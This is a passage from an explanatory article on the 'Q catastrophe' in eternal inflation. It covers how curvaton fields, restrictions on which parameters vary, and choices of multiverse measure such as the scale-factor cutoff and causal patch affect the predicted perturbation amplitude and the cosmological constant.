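More curvatons improve the odds. With N fields of equal mass, χ is the distance from the origin in an N-dimensional space, where there is more room at large distances. This favours large χ, and so small Q:

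$$dP(Q) \propto Q^{2-N}\,dQ$$

With three fields, equal logarithmic intervals of Q are equally likely, and our value is unremarkable. With five, $10^{-6}$ would be 100 times more likely than $10^{-5}$. There is no other reason in the model to choose three fields. The predicted relation between Λ and Q is the same for any number of fields.

### Where the anthropic window ends

If the distribution rises with Q, a typical observer lives near the upper edge of the anthropic window, so the predicted Q depends on where this edge is. Garriga and Vilenkin suggest that it may be closer to $10^{-5}$ than to $10^{-4}$. In a denser galaxy, passing stars would more often disturb the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, and send comets towards the Earth. Supernovae would also explode nearby more often. Both comets and supernovae could cause mass extinctions. Intelligent life took about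 100 million years to evolve after the last major extinction, which is similar to the typical interval between extinctions. Garriga and Vilenkin take this as a sign that we are close to the limit. This is weak evidence, because if extinctions happen at random, the time since the last one is usually comparable to the average interval, whether or not extinctions limit the evolution of observers. Garriga and Vilenkin did not estimate how the extinction rate would change with Q.

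More detailed work suggests that planets can survive at higher values of Q than earlier estimates implied. Those estimates gave each galaxy a single density, but real galaxies are less dense towards the edge, where planets can keep their orbits. Adams, Coppess and Bloch (2015), in *Planets in Other Universes*, simulated about a million encounters between planetary systems and passing stars. In a galaxy with the mass of the Milky Way, encounters disrupt more than half of the planetary systems within a billion years only if Q is above about 0.01. About 3% survive even as Q approaches 1.

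Dense galaxies also have bright night skies, which can overheat a planet. But at some distance from the centre, the starlight alone would keep water liquid on almost any planet, even one without a star of its own. This zone could contain up to 20% of a galaxy's stars, and Adams and colleagues estimate that the zone would be largest for a Q between 0.01 and 0.1. They conclude that stellar encounters and radiation set no well-defined upper limit on Q. Other effects may limit Q, since very large perturbations could turn much of the matter into black holes, and planets that form in so much starlight might be dry.

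The table gives the chance of a Q no larger than $10^{-5}$ for different upper edges. It assumes a lower edge of $10^{-6}$ and an anthropic factor that is constant between the two edges.

| Upper edge | One curvaton | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 11% | 31% | 68% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.01% | 0.9% | 33% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 25% |

If Adams and colleagues are right, the model with one curvaton fails badly, though not exponentially, while the model with three hardly suffers.

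Q could also have an upper limit for physical reasons. Linde and Mukhanov point out that the decaying inflaton may produce curvaton particles. These add energy without adding perturbations, so Q cannot exceed $H/(2\pi C)$, where C measures the energy in the particles. If C were $10^4 H$, the maximum would be $1.6\times10^{-5}$, just above the observed value. But this requires a carefully tuned transition from inflation to the hot universe.

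### Observational tests

Perturbations from a single inflaton follow a bell curve almost exactly, while those from a curvaton deviate from it slightly. A number called $f_{NL}^{local}$ measures the deviation. For the simplest curvaton, *Three Advanced Lectures on Inflation* (2026) derives

$$f_{NL}^{local} = \frac{5}{4\,r_{dec}} - \frac{5}{3} - \frac{5\,r_{dec}}{6}$$

where $r_{dec}$ measures the curvaton's share of the energy when it decays. If it dominates by then, $r_{dec} = 1$ and the result is −5/4. If its share is small, its own variations must be large to produce the observed Q, and the deviation becomes too large, as *Dynamical Solution to the Eta Problem in Spectator Field Models* (2025) explains.

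Chudaykin, Ivanov and Philcox (2025), in *Reanalyzing DESI DR1*, combined galaxy positions with the cosmic background radiation and found a value of −0.0 ± 4.1. At two standard deviations, this requires $r_{dec}$ to be at least about one eighth. A curvaton that dominates before it decays therefore remains possible, and *Collider-observable curvaton* (2026) finds that deviations of order one are compatible with the data. Observers would need errors several times smaller to tell −5/4 from zero. A clear detection of this kind of deviation would rule out single-field inflation.

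Gravitational waves from inflation test the inflaton's potential. Their strength depends on H, and the tensor-to-scalar ratio compares it with the strength of the density perturbations. *Inflation at the End of 2025* (2025) derives an upper limit of 0.034 on this ratio. *Constraints on non-canonical chaotic inflation from ACT DR6 and BICEP/Keck data* (2026) uses a limit of 0.038, which excludes even a linear potential, whose predicted ratio is 0.066. A quadratic potential predicts about twice that ratio. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) lists $\phi^4$ as excluded at more than three standard deviations.

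These exclusions assume that the inflaton produces the perturbations. If a curvaton produces them instead, H can be lower and the gravitational waves too weak to detect, so power-law potentials become possible again. The spectral index still provides a test. It measures how the perturbations vary with scale, and would be 1 if they were equal on all scales. Curvaton perturbations vary slightly because they depend on H, which falls slowly during inflation. For an inflaton potential $\phi^n$ and a very light curvaton, the index is about $1 - n/120$ on the largest scales we observe, which gives 0.983 for the quadratic potential and 0.967 for $\phi^4$. The measured value is 0.968 from the background radiation alone and 0.973 with galaxy data added, each with an error of 0.003. A quadratic inflaton therefore fits poorly even with a curvaton, while $\phi^4$ fits fairly well.

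### When the expansion rate also varies

The curvaton calculation held the inflaton potential fixed, but the potential should vary in a landscape. Feldstein and colleagues object that H then varies too, and the volume depends exponentially on H. Since Q is H/χ, its distribution should generally become exponential again.

Garriga and Vilenkin considered a curvaton model in which the inflaton coupling λ varies. The volume factor pushes λ down until the universe becomes too cold after inflation or contains too little ordinary matter, so nearly all observers live where λ has about the same very small value. At that value, the inflaton's own perturbations are negligible and H is effectively fixed, so Q follows the mild curvaton distribution.

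This works if χ can take any value, since the favoured H can then occur with any Q. But χ rarely exceeds $H^2/m_\chi$, so Q rarely falls below $m_\chi/H$. A larger Q therefore permits a smaller H, which in power-law models means more expansion. Volume weighting would then favour large Q exponentially, unless something stopped H from falling before it reached $m_\chi/Q$. Even a limit on H from temperature or ordinary matter usually stops the fall only where observers have become exponentially rare, a drawback that Hall and colleagues identified in their runaway problem.

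Linde and Mukhanov raise another difficulty. If both fields have quadratic potentials, eternal inflation usually lasts long enough for quantum jumps to carry χ beyond the Planck mass, which makes it large enough to drive inflation itself. Because χ is lighter than the original inflaton, it rolls down its potential more slowly and is left to drive the last stage of inflation. Its mass then determines both Q and the amount of expansion, which is the original problem. An additional mass proportional to H during inflation would keep χ small. But this mass comes from a coupling to the curvature of space, and the inflaton could have the same coupling, which would solve the problem without a curvaton.

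### Restricting what varies

If no parameter of inflation scans, neither does Q, and the original prediction for Λ applies, with Λ still able to vary through other parts of the theory. But volume weighting then no longer explains why the inflaton potential is flat. Feldstein and colleagues prefer models in which Q and the number of e-folds both vary but share no scanning parameter.

In the quadratic model, the inflaton mass sets Q and also limits how high the field can start. If instead the potential is quadratic only up to about 10 Planck masses, whatever the inflaton mass, every region gets at most about 100 e-folds, and the volume factor no longer favours any value of Q. The coupling to curvature that Linde and Mukhanov describe has this effect. With a coupling strength ξ, the field cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\xi}$ in Planck units, nor the number of e-folds $1/(4\xi)$, so ξ must be below 1/240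 to allow 60 e-folds.

The limit on the field has to be almost independent of the inflaton mass. If the limit were 1% higher in regions with one value of Q than in regions with another, the first regions would expand by about two more e-folds, which would multiply their volume by about 400.

Hybrid inflation needs two changes. First, the constant energy $M^4$ must be the same everywhere. This could be because M is the energy at which the forces of particle physics unify, so that a different M would change the strengths of the electromagnetic and nuclear forces, which life tolerates only within a narrow range. The inflaton mass can still vary, so volume weighting still explains the flat potential. But this mass would affect both Q and the expansion if the inflaton produced the perturbations, so the second change is that a curvaton must produce them instead. Because H depends only on M, varying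 the inflaton mass does not bring back the exponential preference for extreme Q.

In these models, about 5 to 10% of the observers who measure our Q should measure a Λ as small as ours, as in the original calculation. The newer star-formation models would lower this figure too. Without the condition on Q, the chance is about $10^{-4}$ for the kind of prior that Graesser and colleagues assumed. Nobody has derived the restrictions from string theory, which is the main weakness of these models. Hall and colleagues describe such a landscape as "carefully designed".

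### A single dominant vacuum

Feldstein and colleagues also consider an initial distribution so uneven that it outweighs the volume factor. In eternal inflation, the vacuum that expands fastest eventually fills most of space. Bubbles of other vacua form inside it at rates proportional to $e^{-S}$, where S depends on the barrier between the two vacua. These rates can differ enormously, even between vacua with similar physics. If there are few habitable vacua, one of them may receive nearly all the volume, and almost every observer would then measure the same Q and Λ.

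To estimate how likely the dominant vacuum is to resemble ours, Feldstein and colleagues treat all habitable vacua as equally likely to dominate and assume that their values of Λ are evenly spread. If Λ can be at most about 100 times the observed value, the chance of a value as small as ours is $10^{-2}$. But a strongly favoured vacuum can dominate even if observers are rare in it. At $10^5$ times our Λ, galaxies need exceptionally large perturbations, and the number of observers falls by a factor of about $e^{100}$, but a difference in the rates at which vacua form could outweigh this. Galaxies become impossible only when Λ exceeds the matter density at the time the first atoms formed, a billion times the observed Λ. The chance therefore lies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$.

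There is no comparable estimate for Q, and no reason to expect the dominant value to lie inside the anthropic window. The scenario also fits badly with a landscape of $10^{1000}$ vacua, which probably contains many habitable ones. If enough of them form at similar rates, the initial distribution becomes smooth and the volume factor again determines which values of Q are most likely.

### A threshold in the inflaton's decay

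Hall and colleagues let the inflaton mass m and Λ vary and look for something that stops the runaway to small m inside the anthropic window. Observers depend on m mainly through other quantities, such as the reheating temperature $T_R$, which the universe reaches when the inflaton decays. If $T_R$ changes very sharply with m, a wide range of temperatures corresponds to a tiny range of masses, over which the volume hardly changes. The condition for a peak inside the window is

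$$\frac{d\ln T_R}{d\ln m} \approx N_e$$

so the longer inflation lasts, the sharper the change must be.

A threshold in the inflaton's decay can provide this. Suppose it decays mainly into pairs of heavy particles of mass $m_X$. This is possible only if m is larger than $2m_X$. Just above this threshold, $T_R \approx T_+\beta^{1/4}$, where $T_+$ is the temperature well above the threshold and $\beta = 1-(2m_X/m)^2$. Near the threshold, equal intervals of m are equal intervals of β, and the volume falls as $e^{-3cN_e\beta}$, with c of order one. In terms of $x = T_R/T_+$, the distribution is

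$$\frac{dP}{d\ln x} \propto x^4\,e^{-3cN_e x^4}$$

For $N_e = 10^5$ and c = 1, it peaks at about x = 1/23, where m exceeds $2m_X$ by only about two parts in a million.

Below the threshold, the inflaton can still decay by a slower route, and the volume keeps growing as m falls. To offset this growth, observers must become exponentially rare at low $T_R$. Hall and colleagues use the baryon asymmetry, the excess of matter over antimatter that survived the early universe. In one theory, this excess comes from decaying heavy neutrinos. If the universe is too cool to produce them in the usual numbers, the excess falls as $T_R^7$. If the excess were about $10^{-10}$ of its value in our universe, gas clouds would cool so slowly that their protons would decay before galaxies could form, assuming a proton lifetime of $10^{36}$ years. Only exceptionally large perturbations could still form galaxies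 in time. The exponent of the resulting suppression grows as about $m^{-27}$, much faster than the number of e-folds, which grows as $1/m$.

In a second version, the heavy particle is one of these neutrinos. This version also predicts that the reheating temperature lies between $10^6$ and $10^7$ GeV and that one of the three ordinary neutrinos is practically massless.

Q is roughly $m/M_{pl}$, so the threshold fixes it at about $2m_X/M_{pl}$, and the original prediction for Λ then applies. But the observed Q requires an $m_X$ of about $5\times10^{12}$ GeV, which is an input to the model. If $m_X$ also varied, volume weighting could favor lower values of both masses. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that each additional inflation parameter that varies may need its own exponential limit. Their numerical predictions also assume that the inflaton has a quadratic potential and produces the perturbations.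 Limits on gravitational waves now exclude this combination for our region, but the threshold mechanism could still work with another potential.

### Different parts of the potential

Linde and Mukhanov think the problem comes from oversimplified models. In power-law inflation, nearly all the expansion happens at very large field values, while the perturbations we observe form during the last 60 e-folds, when the field is around 10 Planck masses or below. A single parameter controls both only if the potential keeps the same simple shape over this whole range, and they see no reason to expect that in the string landscape. One could adjust the potential at large field values to maximise the expansion, then adjust it at small field values to give any Q between 0 and 1. They therefore think it is premature to use anthropic reasoning to argue for the curvaton.

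This undermines the estimates of $e^{100{,}000}$ and more. Feldstein and colleagues' generic argument compares the most expanded regions for each Q, but if the upper part of the potential can be the same for every Q, its contribution cancels.

But the last stage adds volume too. If the field moves a distance Δφ during this stage, at an energy density V, the standard formulas for Q and the number of e-folds give

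$$N_{last} \sim \frac{Q\,M_{pl}\,\Delta\phi}{\sqrt{V}}$$

At fixed V and Δφ, a slope ten times flatter raises Q from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ and increases the number of e-folds from 60 to 600, which multiplies the volume by $e^{1{,}620}$. A larger V can also raise Q without adding e-folds, but volume weighting favours the flatter regions. Separating the two parts of the potential therefore makes the exponential much smaller but does not remove it. Removing it would also require the length of the last stage to be independent of Q, which again means restricting what varies.

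## How the choice of measure keeps or removes the problem

The models above keep the volume factor $e^{3N_e}$ and change the physics of inflation. But the factor comes from one way of counting observers, and other ways of counting remove it.

### Why the answer depends on the cutoff

With infinitely many observers of every kind, the share who measure a given Q depends on the order in which we count them. Similarly, the share of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which we list them. In the usual order, half are even. If we instead repeat a pattern of two odd numbers followed by one even number, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third are even.

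The usual remedy is to follow a patch of inflating space, count the observations of each kind that happen before a cutoff time $t_c$, take the ratio, and let $t_c$ grow without limit. The ratio converges to a value that doesn't depend on the starting patch but does depend on how one defines time across the multiverse. Because the volume grows exponentially, most of what exists at any time has only just formed. If the number of observations grows as $e^{3t}$, 95% of those before the cutoff happen in the last unit of $t$. Drawing the cutoff slightly earlier in some regions than in others therefore changes the result, however late the cutoff is.

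### Measures that keep the volume factor

The pocket-based measure, which Garriga, Vilenkin and others developed, first counts the pocket universes of each kind and then compares the number of observers in a spherical sample of each. The spheres start out the same size, so one in a pocket that inflates for longer ends up with more volume and more observers. Linde's "gauge-invariant" measure uses a time cutoff but sets it separately for each kind of pocket, so the result hardly depends on the definition of time. Because the cutoffs are separate, a pocket that takes longer to inflate is not given less weight for the delay.

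Winitzki (2008), in *A volume-weighted measure for eternal inflation*, compares several measures in a toy landscape. One inflating vacuum decays into two kinds of pocket at rates $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$, and these then go through $N_1$ and $N_2$ e-folds of slow roll. The pocket-based and gauge-invariant measures both give

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{\Gamma_1\,e^{3N_1}}{\Gamma_2\,e^{3N_2}}$$

so both lead to extreme values of Q. Winitzki's own measure makes the preference for long inflation even stronger. It looks only at the rare starting regions where inflation happens to end everywhere, which leaves a finite volume to count, and then takes the limit of large volumes. If both kinds of pocket form at the same small rate Γ but one expands far more, that one gains an additional factor of about 1/Γ.

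### The scale-factor cutoff

In *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) use scale-factor time t, which increases by one whenever lengths in the surrounding space grow by a factor of e. For an imagined dust of test particles that spreads out as space expands, the cutoff comes where the density of the dust first drops below a chosen value. A slow roll of $N_e$ e-folds takes exactly $N_e$ units of this time.

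The calculation uses two rates:

- **γ** is the growth rate of the multiverse. The volume that begins slow roll between the times $t_q$ and $t_q + dt_q$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma t_q}dt_q$. If all space kept inflating, γ would be exactly 3. It is slightly smaller because some volume decays into vacua with a zero or negative Λ, where inflation ends for good. In the long run the slowest-decaying vacuum sets the size of this loss, so $\gamma \approx 3 - \kappa_D$, where $\kappa_D$ is that vacuum's decay rate per e-fold.
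- **$\kappa_I$** is the rate per e-fold at which regions in slow roll decay into another vacuum. A fraction $e^{-\kappa_I N_e}$ of the volume survives until the end of slow roll.

A region that begins slow roll at $t_q$ finishes at $t_q + N_e$. To count, it has to finish before $t_c$, so it must begin before $t_c - N_e$. The total volume that begins slow roll early enough is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{t_c-N_e} e^{\gamma t_q}\,dt_q = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,e^{\gamma(t_c-N_e)}$$

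which depends on $N_e$ as $e^{-\gamma N_e}$. This volume then grows by a factor of $e^{3N_e}$, and a fraction $e^{-\kappa_I N_e}$ of it survives. If all regions develop in the same way after inflation, the number of observers who see $N_e$ e-folds is proportional to the product of the three factors:

$$P(N_e) \propto e^{-\gamma N_e}\times e^{3N_e}\times e^{-\kappa_I N_e} = e^{(3-\gamma-\kappa_I)N_e}$$

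The volume factor still contributes the 3 in the exponent. But a region that inflates for longer must have started earlier, when there was less volume, which contributes the −γ. The total is $3-\gamma-\kappa_I \approx \kappa_D - \kappa_I$. This is extremely close to zero because vacua usually decay exponentially slowly, and slightly negative because $\kappa_D$ is by definition the smallest decay rate.

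Under the pocket-based measure, a region with 70 e-folds has $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, times the weight of a region with 60. Under the scale-factor cutoff, its volume still grows by an extra factor of $e^{30}$, but it has to start slow roll ten units of time earlier, when only about $10^{-13}$ as much volume was entering slow roll. The two regions therefore have about the same weight.

With a quadratic potential, the numbers of e-folds at $Q = 10^{-5}$ and $Q = 10^{-6}$ differ by 900,000, so the cancellation works only if $\kappa_I$, the decay rate of slow-roll regions, is well below $10^{-6}$. If the decay were faster, the cutoff would favour short inflation and therefore a large Q, but De Simone and colleagues expect the rates to be far too small for this. The same argument removes the preference for extreme values of the Planck mass.

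The scale-factor cutoff also removes the main attraction of volume weighting, which is that the extra volume produced by flat potentials makes up for their rarity. Inflation multiplies the curvature of space by $e^{-2N_e}$, so measures that favour long inflation predict a curvature far too small to detect. The scale-factor cutoff allows a detectable curvature if the landscape contains enough vacua with short inflation. Detecting curvature would therefore count against volume weighting.

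### The youngness paradox

Using ordinary clock time gives absurd results. The fastest-expanding vacuum then sets the growth rate of the whole multiverse, and its expansion rate $H_{max}$ may be close to the Planck scale. Observers who evolve a billion years faster than we did can live in regions that formed a billion years later, and there are about $\exp(10^{60})$ times as many of those regions. Nearly everyone should therefore have evolved much earlier in cosmic history than we did, a problem called the youngness paradox. Observers who evolved a billion years faster would measure a background radiation temperature of 2.9 degrees above absolute zero, while we measure 2.73. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the difference is harmless, because the volume available to observers at our temperature is about 0.8 times that available at 2.9 degrees.

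This rule, called the proper-time cutoff, also reverses the preference for long inflation. One e-fold at an expansion rate H takes a time 1/H, during which the multiverse grows by a factor of $e^{3H_{max}/H}$. If H is $10^{-5}$ of $H_{max}$, each additional e-fold multiplies a region's volume by $e^3$ but reduces the number of such regions by a factor of $e^{300{,}000}$.

### What remains of the predictions for Q and Λ

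Under the scale-factor cutoff, the distribution of Q depends on the landscape's prior, on how inflation populates the vacua, and on the anthropic factor. Nobody can calculate the prior yet, and some priors would still make the observed Q unlikely. With a flat prior on the inflaton's coupling, for example, a Q near $10^{-4}$ is 100 times more likely than one near $10^{-5}$, even before counting the wider range of Λ that a larger Q allows. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* finds that observation favours a prior that is nearly uniform in the logarithm of Q. Such a prior is a much weaker requirement than one that cancels an exponential, but it is inferred from the observed Q, so it does not predict Q.

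The predicted Λ changes too. De Simone and colleagues counted matter in galaxies of at least $10^{12}$ solar masses and allowed 5 billion years for observers to evolve. Once Λ dominates, space expands exponentially and soon reaches the cutoff, so values more than about ten times the observed one are very unlikely. With negative values included, the observed Λ lies within two standard deviations of the mean if observers can live until the final collapse, and within one if they can live only while space is still expanding. The fit is still good with a minimum galaxy mass of $10^{10}$ solar masses, so Vilenkin's requirement that observers live only in giant galaxies matters less here.

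Bousso, Hall and Nomura (2009) dispute this result in *Multiverse Understanding of Cosmological Coincidences*. The scale-factor cutoff follows individual dust particles, and particles that fall into a galaxy stop moving apart, so the late expansion does not bring the cutoff closer for observers in galaxies. The limit on Λ is then Weinberg's again, which rises with the density of galaxies. They calculate that the observed Λ is 139 times below this limit, which is too low at the two-sigma level for a flat prior. A modified version of the cutoff restores the penalty on a large Λ. Both versions remove the volume factor, but they differ in how much a larger Q raises the limit on Λ.

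### Counting within one causal region

The causal patch measure counts only the observations from which light could reach the end of a single worldline, the path of one particle through space and time. The causal diamond measure also requires that light could have reached those observations from the point on that worldline where inflation ended. Expansion after inflation determines the size of both regions, so additional e-folds of inflation add no observers. In Winitzki's toy landscape, the causal patch gives $p_1/p_2 = \Gamma_1/\Gamma_2$, which does not depend on $N_1$ or $N_2$.

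Both measures also give less weight to a large Λ. Once Λ dominates, the expansion carries other galaxies out of the region, and the number of observers left inside falls exponentially. Galaxies therefore have to form early enough for observers to evolve before Λ dominates.

Bousso and Leichenauer (2009), in *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse*, worked out the consequences when Λ, Q and the curvature of space all vary. They modelled star formation for positive and negative Λ up to 100,000 times the observed size, and for Q from a tenth to 100 times its observed value. Their prior was flat in Λ and in the logarithm of Q, which they considered the most optimistic of the reasonable choices for Q. They assumed either that observers appear a fixed 5 or 10 billion years after their stars form, or that the number of observers is proportional to the entropy that stars produce, mainly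 by heating dust.

If observers appear a fixed 5 or 10 billion years after their stars form, the most likely Λ hardly depends on Q. Larger perturbations make stars form earlier, but Λ still must not dominate much before the observers appear. This removes the factor of $Q^3$ behind the original large-Q catastrophe. The probability per logarithmic interval still rises with Q, but only logarithmically, because slightly more matter turns into stars. If observers instead follow entropy production, they appear earlier when Q is larger, and the most likely Λ again grows as $Q^3$. The distribution then extends to large values of both Q and Λ, up to the point where stars would have to form before the first atoms. Even so, the values we observe are not very unlikely.

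With the causal diamond, the observed values lie within two standard deviations in nearly every distribution that Bousso and Leichenauer calculated, and within three in all of them. The results are weakest when Λ can be negative, and negative values are 12 to 25 times more probable than positive ones if Q varies too. The causal patch does about as well if space is flat. But if curvature dominates before a negative Λ does, the number of observers in the patch grows as $1/\Lambda^2$, which outweighs the rarity of small values. Most observers should then find a negative Λ of the smallest size in the landscape. The causal patch avoids the runaway in Q but can produce one in Λ. It avoids this second runaway if the landscape contains hardly any smaller values, if inflation always lasts long enough to make curvature negligible, or if the measure applies only where Λ is positive.

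Bousso, Hall and Nomura considered priors that rise towards large Q. Such a prior needs a cutoff, and they suggested the point where the background radiation can cool the gas in even the largest galaxies, at a Q of about 0.0024, or 120 times the observed value. With the causal patch and a prior that rises as $Q^{1/4}$ or $Q^{1/2}$ per logarithmic interval, our Q is within one standard deviation of the median. A rise steeper than about $Q^{1.3}$ would put it more than two standard deviations away. A flat prior on the inflaton's coupling rises as $Q^2$, so it is too steep unless the priors on other parameters compensate. Bousso and colleagues assume that galaxies beyond the cutoff contain no observers, but say they cannot explain why. Adams and colleagues found that habitable planets are possible at even larger Q, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

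In *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting*, Page (2008) proposes weighting a universe by the average density of observations in it instead of their total number. Two universes with the same density count equally, however much each has expanded, so the weighting no longer favors larger volumes. Page's aim was to avoid Boltzmann brains, momentary observers produced by random fluctuations, which could vastly outnumber ordinary observers in a universe that lasts forever. The proposal does not specify how to combine different moments in a universe's history, and Page calls it somewhat ad hoc.

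### Choosing a measure by its predictions

Garriga and Vilenkin (2008), in *Holographic multiverse*, use the Q catastrophe, the youngness paradox and Boltzmann brains to test measures. There is no accepted theory of how to count observers, so they use failed predictions to narrow down the candidates.

A measure chosen because it fits Q gets no support from fitting Q, but it can still be tested in other ways. The scale-factor cutoff's prediction for Λ is a separate check, because we can show that the cutoff removes the volume factor without using Λ. A more serious difficulty is that too many measures pass such tests. In *Phenomenology of the CAH+ measure*, Salem and Vilenkin (2011) examined another cutoff, based on the size of the horizon, and found that it fits Λ and has no known defects. They doubt that such tests will ever single out one measure, and think that a fundamental theory will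 have to do so.

Q is also a weaker test of a measure than the youngness paradox. The proper-time cutoff fails the youngness test in almost any landscape with a fast-expanding vacuum. The pocket-based measure fails the Q test only if the same parameters control Q and the length of inflation, so one could keep the measure and conclude that different parameters control them, for example because a curvaton generates the perturbations. Garriga and Vilenkin accept this, though they still regard correlations between Q and the length of inflation as a potential nuisance.

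Deriving the measure from theory has not settled which one to use either. Garriga and Vilenkin conjecture that a simpler theory on the future boundary of spacetime describes the whole multiverse. Ignoring details below a certain size in that theory gives a measure close to the scale-factor cutoff. Sloan and Silk instead derive volume weighting from classical mechanics. Only ratios of lengths are observable, so the total volume of space is not, but it is still a variable in the equations. Under Liouville's theorem, a set of possible states keeps the same total size as it evolves, provided all the variables are included. Inflation stretches the unobservable volume, so a probability distribution over the observable quantities alone acquires a weight equal to the expansion.

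Sloan and Silk reply that the Q catastrophe depends on the distribution of parameters in the landscape, which they do not address, and on simple potentials, which are only a small fraction of the possibilities. They also object that the scale-factor cutoff is incompatible with Liouville's theorem, because regions with different initial conditions reach the cutoff at different rates. But their derivation follows a single region through slow roll, so it does not determine how many regions start at each time. The calculation of De Simone and colleagues contains the same factor $e^{3N_e}$, but there the number of regions that start at each time cancels it.

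Hartle and Srednicki reject the assumption that we are typical observers, on which all these tests rely. In their proposal, as Page describes it, the probability of an observation is the probability that it occurs somewhere. In an eternally inflating universe, someone is practically certain to measure a Q of $10^{-5}$, so there is no catastrophe. The same is true of every other possible Q and every possible Λ, so the proposal also removes the anthropic prediction of Λ. Page objects that these probabilities do not add up to one, because different observations can occur in different places.

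Physicists still use volume weighting to argue against particular models. A 2025 study of eternal inflation near inflection points applies it to models that produce primordial black holes, which would have formed from very large perturbations in the early universe. These models need a nearly flat stretch of the inflaton potential around an inflection point. Quantum jumps can hold the field there, and the few regions where this happens may expand so much that they dominate the total volume. A region with the history the models assume for ours would then be atypical. This argument no longer works under the scale-factor cutoff, because a region that stays longer on the flat stretch must also have started earlier.
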